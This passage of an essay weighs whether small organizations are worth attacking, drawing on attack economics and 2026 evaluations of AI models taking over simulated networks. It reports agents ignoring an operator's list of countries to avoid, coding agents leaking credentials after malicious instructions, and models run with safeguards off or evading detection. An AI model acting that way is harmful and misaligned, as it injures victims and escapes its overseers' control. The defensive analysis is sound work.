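| $5.00 | $500,000 | $200,000 | −$300,000 |
| $2.00 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $0.50 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) shows that, in general, attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of targets that yield anything is greater than C/(G + C), where C is now the cost of one attack and G is the gain from a successful attack minus that cost. In the example, G + C is $2,000, so more than 1 in 400 targets must yield something if an attack costs $5, and more than 1 in 4,000 if it costs $0.50.

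While attacks cost $5, nobody attacks the 100 organizations that would pay, so any one of them would gain nothing by spending money to fix its weakness. When the cost drops to $0.50, an organization that hasn't fixed its weakness loses $2,000, although its defenses haven't changed. The fix would now be worth buying. It would protect the organization, but the attacker would lose only one victim in 100, which isn't enough to call off the campaign. The attacker's cost therefore determines whether an attack happens, and the organization's defenses matter only if it does.

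In this example, a weak organization's breach probability goes from about zero to near certainty as the cost of an attack falls below $2. Real attackers have different skills and costs, so the change would be more gradual, but the probability could still rise much faster than costs fall. A team can learn something from ten years without an attack about what attacks cost then, but very little about its own defenses and not much about next year.

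### Scalable and targeted attacks

An attacker doesn't have to try everyone. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Doubling the number of targets hardly raises the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam or a worm, but it doubles the cost of a targeted attack, which needs effort for each victim. In a conference talk that year, reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said that with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible."

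Herley compared mass and targeted attacks using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, valued at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people for $2,800. To do as well as the spammer, the targeted attacker must earn about 900,000 times as much per person approached. Higher success rates can't close that gap. In one experiment, personalized phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones fooled 16%, a difference of only 4.5 times. On the spam campaign's figures, personalizing a message was worthwhile only if it added less than about $0.00002 to the cost, which ruled out any human involvement.

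A targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth far more than average. This is possible only if value is concentrated in a few victims and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average amount. Identifying the people whose money can be stolen is harder, because a thief gains nothing from a rich person whose bank would reverse the transfer.

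Suppose that one target in 10,000 would pay and the attacker can afford 20 attempts per success. Herley calculates that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among paying targets as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it. In another of Herley's examples, the attacker ranks a paying target above a non-paying one nine times out of ten. If attacking the top-ranked 1% of people would still lose money, the attacker's best plan reaches only about 5% of those who would have paid.

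Scammers can get around this by making victims identify themselves. Herley argues that this is why so many emails offering a share of a fortune mention Nigeria. Most people recognize the scam and delete the email, so the scammer spends time only on the few who reply.

Attackers can sort organizations more easily than individuals when the organizations' weakness is visible from outside. In the example with one paying target in 1,000, an attack costing $5 needs one in 400, so the attacker only has to find a sign that identifies a group where paying targets are 2.5 times as common. A website that shows an outdated software version might be enough. Herley notes that defenders can see whatever attackers can see, so a small team could spend an hour checking its own systems from the outside.

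### The work-averse attacker

The model so far explains why some attacks never happen. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) tests a related idea on attacks that did. It assumes that a reliable exploit costs a lot to build and almost nothing to maintain. As owners install fixes, the exploit earns less, and the attacker builds another only when the old one no longer earns enough. The attacker waits longer if a new exploit is expensive compared with what each victim yields, and builds it sooner if it would reach many machines that the old one can't.

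The model predicts that mass attackers will build only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would reach no new machines. It also predicts that they will choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and that at least 100 days or so will pass between one exploit and the next.

The data came from the security company Symantec, which recorded attacks on more than a million customers' computers for up to three years each. The researchers built about 2.3 million records, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on similar machines, and sorted the pairs into three types. If attackers avoid work, the later attack should usually use the same flaw as the earlier one. It should less often use a new flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a new flaw in the same version.

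The results mostly fit. Repeat attacks using the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. It took roughly 800 days for attackers to become more likely to use a new flaw than the old one, and after 1,000 days about 20% of later attacks still used the old flaw. Attackers also favored flaws that were easy to exploit. Earlier work by Allodi and Massacci had found that mass attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 known vulnerabilities, so fixing those 100 would have stopped most of the attacks.

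Internet Explorer was the one clear exception. Attackers had used two different flaws in the same version, but the researchers found from the published code that the second exploit was the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed, so it had taken almost no work to build. This supports the model better than a result with no exceptions would have, because attackers stopped holding back only where a new exploit took so little work. In the model's mathematics, too, if a new exploit takes no work, the work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful one of traditional security advice, who may use any flaw at any time.

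The researchers collected the study's data in 2013, and the evidence is thinnest for server software, which a small team with a public website has most reason to worry about. For that software, the second and third types of pair were almost equally common. The statistical model also explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. The researchers consider another explanation, that very few people can write good exploits and those people are busy. They doubt it because several sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out. Skilled labor limits attacks under both explanations, so the difference may not matter much to a defender.

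### Attackers and routes that the argument leaves out

Florêncio and Herley explicitly limit their model to consumers, not businesses, and to attackers who want money and don't know their victims. It excludes people motivated by revenge, jealousy, curiosity or the desire for fame, as well as any attacker who wants one particular target. A small organization can have enemies that most consumers don't, such as a banned forum member, a former employee or somebody who objects to its work. These people may only want to get in, in which case the difficulty of turning access into money doesn't protect the organization.

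Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into a Twitter account and an iTunes account and wiped several devices. Herley notes that anyone hoping to make money from this would have been disappointed, but Honan still lost the data.

The argument also predicts what an attacker gains, while a defender cares about what the organization and its users lose, and the two can differ enormously. Florêncio and Herley set aside vandalism, in which the attacker gains little and the victim loses a lot. An archive of private messages might sell for nothing, yet its publication could ruin someone.

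Some valuable targets look ordinary. A five-person charity may hold the login to a large partner's systems, or unpublished research that a competitor would pay for. Targeted attackers, who choose their victims before breaking in, overlook the charity as long as its value isn't visible from outside. But a scalable attack reaches it along with everyone else, and the attacker can look through the results afterwards. Infected computers are cheap because the average one is worth little, so a buyer who knew what to look for could get a bargain.

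Attackers can also reach an organization through a supplier, such as its website host or the maker of a plug-in it uses. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 customers, each worth $2 to an attacker on average. Attacking the customers one by one would lose money if each attack cost $5, but breaking into the supplier for $15,000 would cost only $1.50 per customer and make a profit of $5,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes this as a threshold. A shared component is usually well defended, and attacking it brings in the police, so it becomes the best target only when enough others depend on it. A customer can't see how close its supplier is to that point.

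The same work distinguishes between criminals who spread their efforts across weakly defended targets, states that hardly care what an attack costs, and people who want to cause disruption. It argues that the risk comes from the worst of these attackers, not the average one. A state is unlikely to attack most small teams, but a team that might interest one should ignore the break-even calculation, because it doesn't limit an attacker with that much money.

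A team that says "we are not worth attacking" assumes that potential attackers want money, and that finding its organization, breaking in and cashing in would cost them more than similar organizations yield on average. The team can lower the yield by holding little that anyone would steal or pay to get back. It can't control the attackers' costs, which stayed high for so long largely because someone had to spend hours on each victim or weeks on each exploit.

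## How far has AI lowered the cost of attacking small organizations?

Attackers used to have to choose between reaching many victims and studying one closely, because studying a victim took a person's time. In May 2025, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and seven colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, remove the need to choose. Because these models can read and reason, they could study every victim as closely as a targeted attacker does, at a price closer to that of a mass attack.

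In their argument, an attack is worth the gain per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. AI lowers the cost of finding flaws, so software with few users becomes worth attacking. It can also raise the gain per victim, by searching each victim's files for whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

### Software that nobody used to attack

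A person has to understand a program before finding a flaw in it, and that takes about as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if the work costs even $1,000, the program needs at least several thousand users before an attacker can expect any profit. Honest researchers also tend to skip programs with few users, which bring little recognition and seldom any reward money. Many flaws in such programs have probably stayed hidden only because nobody had a reason to look for them.

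The researchers tried this on 200 extensions (small add-on programs) for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. An AI agent flagged 54 possible flaws, and human reviewers confirmed 19, three of them severe. Almost two in three alarms were false, which is less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender, who has to check all 54. If AI mistakes cause a tenth of an attacker's attempts to fail, the attack is worth a tenth less.

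Extensions were an easy case, because their code is short and anyone can read it. The researchers also thought in 2025 that AI could not yet find new flaws in popular, well-tested software. The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 warning about Claude Mythos made clear that this limit had not lasted. Geller (2026) reports a similar result for internet-connected devices in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. A small team now has less reason to count on its unusual software to keep attackers away.

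### Extortion fitted to the victim

Victims of ordinary ransomware can refuse to pay if they have good backups, so many gangs also threaten to publish the data they stole. The gangs usually threaten to release it in bulk, with little idea of what is in it, but AI can read it for them.

To measure how well, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compared AI models with a conventional tool of the kind companies use to spot secrets leaving their networks:

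| | Conventional tool | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Slightly more than 300 | More than 600 |
| Share of reported passwords that were real | Just under 70% | More than 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails (2025 prices) | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

At those prices, the AI was the better choice for a thief who valued a password at more than about $0.40. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the counts, because people emailed passwords far more often when Enron was in business than they do now.

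A different test matters more for extortion. The researchers gave an AI model all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. In one case it correctly inferred that the employee was having an affair with a coworker. The model drew on the whole collection, so no single email had to reveal the affair. Only one of the models they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do this reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or roughly $20 or more for each of the 150 employees. A thief who found only one such secret would have had to extort that whole amount from one person to break even.

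Their other tests had mixed results. Searching a million images from the public web at about a cent each found 12 real financial documents, at more than $800 per document. Searching 680 recordings of Enron phone calls cost at most $15 and found three conversations that incriminated the company. The second result is the better guide to what would happen after a break-in, because damaging material makes up a much larger share of an organization's own files than of the internet at large.

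These prices are all from the first half of 2025, and they were already falling fast. One model in the study cost less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 cost at its 2023 launch and was better at finding passwords. If the price of finding the affair fell by the same factor, it would be well under a dollar per employee.

AI may remove a protection that organizations working in languages other than English didn't know they had. In a sample of the emails, the conventional tool found roughly 330 passwords in English but 21 when the researchers translated the sample into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The AI's count changed by no more than 6%.

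Tailored extortion can cause losses that a small organization's backups don't prevent, because restoring files doesn't remove the threat to publish them. The extortionist can also bypass the organization and approach the people whose data it holds. An archive of 6,000 readers' private messages might contain nothing that embarrasses the nonprofit storing it, but several secrets that individual readers would pay to keep private. Those readers would bear the entire loss, and it would never appear in the nonprofit's accounts.

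### Organizations that expect no attack

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply the economics to what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a 2025 UK government survey of businesses, in which only 32% had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies also tend to raise their security spending sharply after a successful attack. Murphy and Stone infer that leaders either don't expect an attack or expect little damage from one. They think this was broadly a sensible bet until AI arrived, considering only the organization's own losses.

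The inference is less certain than the figures. A business that can't afford an engineer, or one that never thought about updates, would give the same survey answers as one that had weighed the risk. Murphy and Stone's main example doesn't look like a deliberate risk either. An audit of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, listed eight problems with how it installed updates and gave dates for fixing them, but the company left them unfixed for years. When a serious flaw became public in March 2017, staff updated most systems within days but missed an old one. Attackers got in through that system two months later, stayed for 76 days and took the records of about 148 million people. Equifax had been warned and had the money to fix the problems, and nobody had decided to leave that system open.

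Murphy and Stone are more convincing on why so many organizations with weak security avoided serious harm. Attacks needed skilled people at most stages, and such people are scarce, partly because the software industry pays them well for legal work. Police have also tracked down and arrested enough attackers to deter others. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken these limits by doing much of the work, coaching people who lack the skills, and removing traces that investigators use.

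They wrote this in August 2025 as a forecast, which assumed that AI would keep improving and that criminals would get hold of capable models without effective safeguards. Tests in 2026 bear on both assumptions. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that AI agents can enable novices to carry out cyberattacks. RAND also saw one AI model use the progress a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. A team that cleans up badly after one incident may therefore be cheaper to attack the next time.

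### What an attempt costs in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight models. A closed model runs only on systems its maker controls, so the maker can monitor customers, block requests and ban people. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model outside its maker's monitoring, so criminals have a reason to prefer open-weight models if those models are good enough.

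AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks, graded from beginner to expert, and on a set of simulated company networks. The network it has used longest has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table pairs each open-weight model with the closed model it roughly matched on the separate tasks. Prices depend on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. A full run on a network used 100 million tokens.

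| Model | Kind | Full run on a network | Each task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost far more than $85 in any rich country. But these prices are for attempts, and none of the four models took over the whole network. GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not the best even when it was new. The 28 cents is the price of a task that DeepSeek never failed, so it reflects the cost of easier work.

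GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like the best closed models from February 2026 on the separate tasks and like one from November 2025 on the networks. AISI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It is more confident in the task results because it used many tasks but only a few networks. Safeguards in the open-weight models hardly interfered with the testing.

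AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. But it measured the gap before any open-weight model had time to match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026, and it declined to predict whether one would.

### The Zero Energy result

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the 20-computer network. AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defenses and no planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6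 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027 (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, Geo News, 2026).

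An ordinary customer couldn't simply have bought that $168 run, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and OpenAI sells them with the safeguards on. The test was also easier than a real attack. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there were no security staff, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. An error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, lacked the newest updates, and ran with one of Windows' security features turned off. Success meant reaching one specific goal, so the results don't show whether the models could have stayed hidden, kept their access or done damage in a live company.

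The lack of security staff makes the result a poor guide to what would happen at a bank, but it matters little for a ten-person team, which has nobody watching its systems either. The lack of cloud services matters more for the small team, because it probably keeps its email and documents with a large provider, and Zero Energy included nothing like that provider's defenses. The result applies more directly to a server that the team runs itself.

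*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws in individual challenges was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evasion was 52%, against 51% for the older model, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Models seem to be improving much faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection.

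AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the AI could have improved the results, and a criminal could supply any of them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organizations on cyber defense, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that the risks every organization must weigh had changed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the details. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those without basic protections, although defenders could probably detect the attacks. It does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The survey figures that Murphy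 and Stone cite suggest that many businesses lack basic protections.

The NCSC says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, which is its most relevant advice on accepted risks.

The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, they would catch up with it between March and June 2027. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost about $34 at GLM-5.2's price. A stronger open-weight model may well cost more per token or need more tokens, so $34 is only a rough guide.

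Whether attacks at these prices endanger small organizations depends on what attackers can earn. In the earlier break-even example, where one organization in 1,000 would yield $2,000, an attempt had to cost less than $2. A run at $168, or even $34, is far too expensive for that group. DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 is cheap enough only if the model succeeds in at least about 60% of its attempts, which is plausible only for easy targets. An attacker who could pick out a group in which one in ten would pay $2,000 could afford the $168. So attacks at today's prices mainly endanger organizations that are very easy to break into and those that visibly have something to lose.

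### What attackers have done so far

Broad breach statistics are too old to show a small team how AI has recently changed its chances of being breached. The data in Verizon's 2026 breach report end in October 2025, six months before the April jump and more than a year before the Zero Energy result.

Later evidence comes from single incidents. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes one that began on August 31, 2026. One operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a product that schools and offices use to manage printers. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. They went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in under four hours, and once the main campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across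 the internet, eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

The campaign's speed is hard to reconcile with the work-averse attackers that Allodi and colleagues described, who kept using old flaws for years, unless building an exploit now takes almost no work. The campaign also moved much faster than most organizations make repairs. Its victims had four days, while Verizon gives a median of 43 days for fully fixing a critical flaw.

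The size of the 2026 campaign is less remarkable than how little time and staff it took, which seems to be new. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers without any help from language models. It relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so slow updating was dangerous well before AI. Murphy and Stone had predicted that AI would turn newly published flaws into attacks faster. The campaign supports their prediction more than it supports Carlini and colleagues' argument about obscure software and tailored extortion, since the agents attacked a widely used product in the same way everywhere.

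Ezra and Zhang wrote in the newsletter of a16z, a venture capital firm, and GreyNoise sells protection against this sort of attack, so both benefit from alarming readers. Still, 395 victims is a specific count, and a small school is the kind of organization that used to assume nobody would bother to attack it.

A second case they describe is weaker evidence about AI's role. In October, details of two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, leaked before a fix was ready. Amazon runs decoy servers to observe attackers, and attempts to exploit the flaws reached them 12 hours before the fix came out. The leak may explain that speed without any AI. Either way, even the strictest update policy would not have protected a small team during those 12 hours.

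Geo News mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. We can learn little about small organizations from these attacks, since governments have always attracted people willing to spend a lot.

### Getting paid and getting caught

AI has made it easier to find a flaw, write an exploit, move through a network, and read the data there. An attacker who wants money also has to collect it and avoid prison, and AI has helped less with those steps.

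Attackers can break into many computers and still earn little. The WannaCry ransomware attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. AI can raise the gain per victim by helping attackers choose victims who would pay and find threats that would persuade them, but attackers still have to collect the money. Banks can still reverse transfers, accomplices are still slow to recruit, and a charity with no money can't pay a ransom, however little computing costs.

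If the cost of attempting an attack falls to about a dollar, more people will try without knowing whether they can make money from it, and more organizations will lose data to attackers who earn nothing.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers avoid arrest in the short term. Investigators identify people partly from the tools they have used before, the hours they work and other habits, and an attack run by AI leaves fewer of these traces. Murphy and Stone admit that investigators will develop new methods. They give reasons for their forecast but no figures on arrests.

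The printer campaign suggests that AI can also add to an attacker's legal risk. The operator gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, and the agents ignored it. Criminals have good reason to care about such lists, because governments that tolerate hackers at home often press them to avoid attacks that would cause trouble abroad. In 2021, the group behind the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, denied intending to cause the shortages that followed. An attacker who can't control which countries are hit may provoke the police they meant to avoid.

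People who attack out of anger don't need to make money from it. The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. For a small organization, AI may have made the most difference to what a banned forum member or bitter former employee can do. Such people used to have the motive without the skill, and AI now supplies some of the skill. They still face legal risk, perhaps more than a stranger would, because they would be the first suspects.

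### Defenders can buy the same help

Anything that makes a flaw easier to find also helps the owner find it. AISI spent two weeks using several leading AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of a test copy of its own research platform, and reports finding and fixing several real problems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, also proposes using AI to spot and investigate attacks and automate the response. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, thinks the long-term effect on security could be positive if technology suppliers use AI to find flaws themselves, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

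An organization has an advantage over attackers in finding flaws in software that it wrote itself and nobody else uses. It has the code, doesn't need to hide, and can search for flaws before putting the software online. An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it only against that organization, and usually gains less than the organization loses. If a breach would cost $38,000, the median small-firm claim, a $200 audit pays for itself by lowering the chance of a breach by about half a percentage point.

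Murphy and Stone cite a theoretical result that supports the same conclusion. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides invest little in searching for flaws, more searching tends to help the attacker, because the defender is unlikely to have found the same flaws. When both invest heavily, more searching helps the defender, who can eventually find and fix nearly everything. A small program has fewer flaws, so a small team might be able to find and fix nearly all of them at modest expense. It would have to keep searching as it changed the code, since new features and even repairs bring new flaws.

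The advantage shifts to the attacker when thousands of organizations share the same software. An attacker can use one exploit against every user, as happened in the printer campaign, while a single small customer would gain little by auditing the product and usually couldn't repair it. The customer depends on the supplier to look for flaws before attackers do, and then has to install the fix quickly.

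Even when searching for flaws is cheap, an organization still has to fix them. AISI had engineering, security and cyber teams available for its two weeks, whereas the ten-person nonprofit has one engineer, who can't work on the dataset while making repairs. False alarms also take up that engineer's time. The Chrome extension test produced 35, although newer models probably produce fewer.

The best time for a team to search its own systems for flaws is before open-weight models catch up with the strongest closed ones. Until then, the team can use those closed models, while an attacker has to get past their safeguards or use a weaker model. If the team fixes a flaw in January, it will be gone when an open-weight model able to find it appears in May. Each new closed model creates another such period, so a team that relies on AI audits has to budget for one every few months.

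## Which protections should a small, fast-moving team keep anyway?

Most young companies put off security, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. A startup usually begins as a few people working from home, often living on savings or credit cards, who don't yet know what anyone will pay for. Venture in Security's *How startups work*, a guide to startups for security specialists, describes a startup's first jobs as finding out what customers need, building something basic to sell, and raising money. The guide describes security as "not urgent until there's something worth protecting" and no more important than survival. Even a company that survives this stage typically has about two years to reach its next milestone or close.

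Suppose a company has a 40% chance of still existing in three years. A breach that would cost it $150,000 at that point is an expected loss of at most $60,000 today, because the company will probably have closed by then. Its users' expected losses don't shrink in the same way, since a company that closes without switching off its database can still leak their data.

Some companies postpone security and do well. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was growing fast in 2019 with no internal security team, according to Latacora's *Bit by bit* (2025). Large customers had begun to ask about security, and a co-founder had tried hard to hire a specialist but hadn't found the right one. Notion then brought in Latacora, a security firm that works with startups. Latacora naturally publishes its success stories, so we can't tell from this example how often postponing goes badly.

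Latacora now thinks that startups with a handful of employees probably need security measures that companies used to adopt as they grew to 50, 100 or even 200 staff (Shonaldmann, 2026, *Slopportunity knocks*). In the incidents Latacora responds to, attackers exploit newly published flaws within hours instead of days. Thieves used to sell stolen logins to other criminals, which gave victims some time to change them, but now they often use the logins almost immediately.

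Latacora sells security services, including the round-the-clock device monitoring that Shonaldmann recommends. Its staff mostly meet companies in trouble, so they can't tell how many startups skip all of these measures and are never harmed. Still, a team can adopt most of the list without paying Latacora.

Venture in Security's guide argues against designing a fully secure product before anyone wants it. Latacora's seven measures mostly protect staff accounts and laptops, and several take an afternoon. A startup could reasonably follow both by refusing a month of design work and adopting Latacora's measures as baseline protections, the low-effort measures that an organization keeps even when it accepts weak security elsewhere.

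Shonaldmann gives no prices. The table has rough price estimates for a team of ten with one engineer. It also adds an eighth measure, holding less data.

| Protection | What it mainly stops | Money, first year | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys or hardware keys | Fake login pages | Nothing for passkeys; $600–$1,200 for two hardware keys each | An hour per person |
| Limits on browser extensions and connected apps | Add-ons that spy on staff | Usually nothing | Half a day, then minutes per request |
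| Waiting period for new software packages | Poisoned updates | Nothing | An hour or two |
| Automatic patching | Attacks on newly published flaws | Little or nothing | Days if automated tests exist, weeks if not |
| No live credentials on laptops | Malware that steals keys and passwords | About $1,000 for a password manager | Three to five days |
| Least privilege | An intruder spreading from one account | Little or nothing | A day, then occasional delays |
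| Monitoring of devices | Malware that is already running | $1,000–$3,000, plus laptops if staff use their own | A day or two, plus alerts |
| Holding less data | Theft of data the team didn't need | Nothing | A day or two |

Doing everything could take the engineer about as long as the four-week project that the hypothetical nonprofit turned down. Without patching, credentials and monitoring, the engineer needs less than a week.

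### Protections that hardly slow a team

A passkey is a secret that a person's phone, laptop or password manager stores in place of a password. At login, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it. The signature works only for the website the passkey belongs to, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use. Codes from an app or text message lack this protection, because an attacker can collect the code on a fake page and enter it on the real site within seconds.

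Hardware keys, small devices that plug into a computer, work the same way as passkeys and give the strongest protection. Passkeys that synchronize between devices give thieves one more place to attack, but Shonaldmann prefers either to a password with a code. Neither helps much once malware is on the laptop, because the malware can steal a logged-in user's session.

Browser extensions can often read every page a person opens, including email. An honest extension becomes dangerous if a criminal buys or hacks its publisher. Connected apps, which staff can allow with one click to read company files or email, carry a similar risk. An administrator can list the extensions and apps that staff may use and block the rest. The list would probably block most of the little-used Chrome extensions in which Carlini and colleagues' AI agent found flaws. The drawback is a short wait when somebody wants a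 new tool. Shonaldmann doesn't suggest restricting programmers' own tools this way, because that would hamper them too much.

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made code that other people publish and update. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving up a login and published malicious versions of packages that people download more than 2 billion times a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these versions were available for about two hours. Any team whose tools fetched the newest version during that time got the malicious code. Waiting three days before installing new versions would have prevented this.

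The evidence for waiting is fairly good. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's examination of ten such attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents in which waiting could have filtered out most of the malicious releases. Both counts include only discovered attacks, so they probably overstate how well waiting works. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant for months.

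A team can delay ordinary updates and still install security fixes quickly. Dependabot, GitHub's free tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default before proposing ordinary releases but proposes security fixes at once, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). If a package's maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, Dependabot treats the fix as an ordinary update and delays it too. The default delay also doesn't cover packages that a programmer or AI agent installs directly, so the team should set the same delay in its installation tools.

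Few projects used Dependabot's cooldown wait while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted it in its first ten months. Of the 75 decisions to adopt it purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker. Many teams seem to leave out a free protection simply because nothing prompts them to consider it.

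*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that teams that wait to install new releases depend on others to install a bad one first and discover the problem. If everybody waited, some attacks might go unnoticed for longer. But security researchers and automated scanners also check new releases, and they can do so before anyone is harmed. One small team has almost no effect on how quickly malicious code is found, so the objection gives it little reason not to wait.

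### Protections that take time

Programmers often keep database passwords and cloud access keys in plain files on their laptops, where malware can find them by searching the disk. Many AI coding agents can also read the whole disk, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction could leak the credentials too. The simplest fix is to move them into a password manager that supplies them only when a program runs. A better one is to give programmers test credentials that can't reach real data, and short-lived access when they need the real systems.

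The better version does slow a team. The engineer has to create test accounts, fill them with invented data, and log in again when each session ends. Faults that appear only with real data become harder to reproduce. A team short of time could set up the password manager now and add the test accounts at the next major change.

Least privilege means giving people access only to what they need. Small companies commonly make everyone an administrator of everything, so one stolen account exposes the whole company. Shonaldmann suggests that staff who need administrator rights use a second account for that work and log out of it when they finish. An intruder on the laptop then usually finds only the everyday account.

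A team of ten can get much of the benefit of restricting access by cutting its administrators from ten to two and leaving ordinary files open to everyone. Restricting ordinary files too is more disruptive in a small team, because a colleague who can't open a folder has to wait for the one person who can grant access. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022*, from Google's DORA research program on software teams, reports a similar problem in larger organizations, where teams may find it harder to change their software independently when a central group controls security requirements.

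Monitoring software watches the programs on each computer for signs of malware. It can't stop every break-in, but it can shorten the time an intruder has. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, which is another reason to keep the software.

Someone has to investigate the alerts, including at night. Shonaldmann doubts that a startup can do this itself and recommends paying an outside service. He also thinks the software is too invasive for personal computers, so the team would have to buy laptops for anyone who uses their own. If a ten-person team postpones one item on the list, it should probably be this one, unless the team writes a lot of software or has reason to expect a targeted attack. Shonaldmann would likely disagree, since he expects programmers' laptops to get malware eventually.

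### Does security slow software delivery?

Automatic patching is the one measure on Latacora's list that should also make a team faster. Dependabot proposes an update, automated tests check that nothing breaks, and the new version goes live without taking the site down. A team with this system could have closed the flaws used in the printer campaign before the attacks began, if the supplier had released a fix by then.

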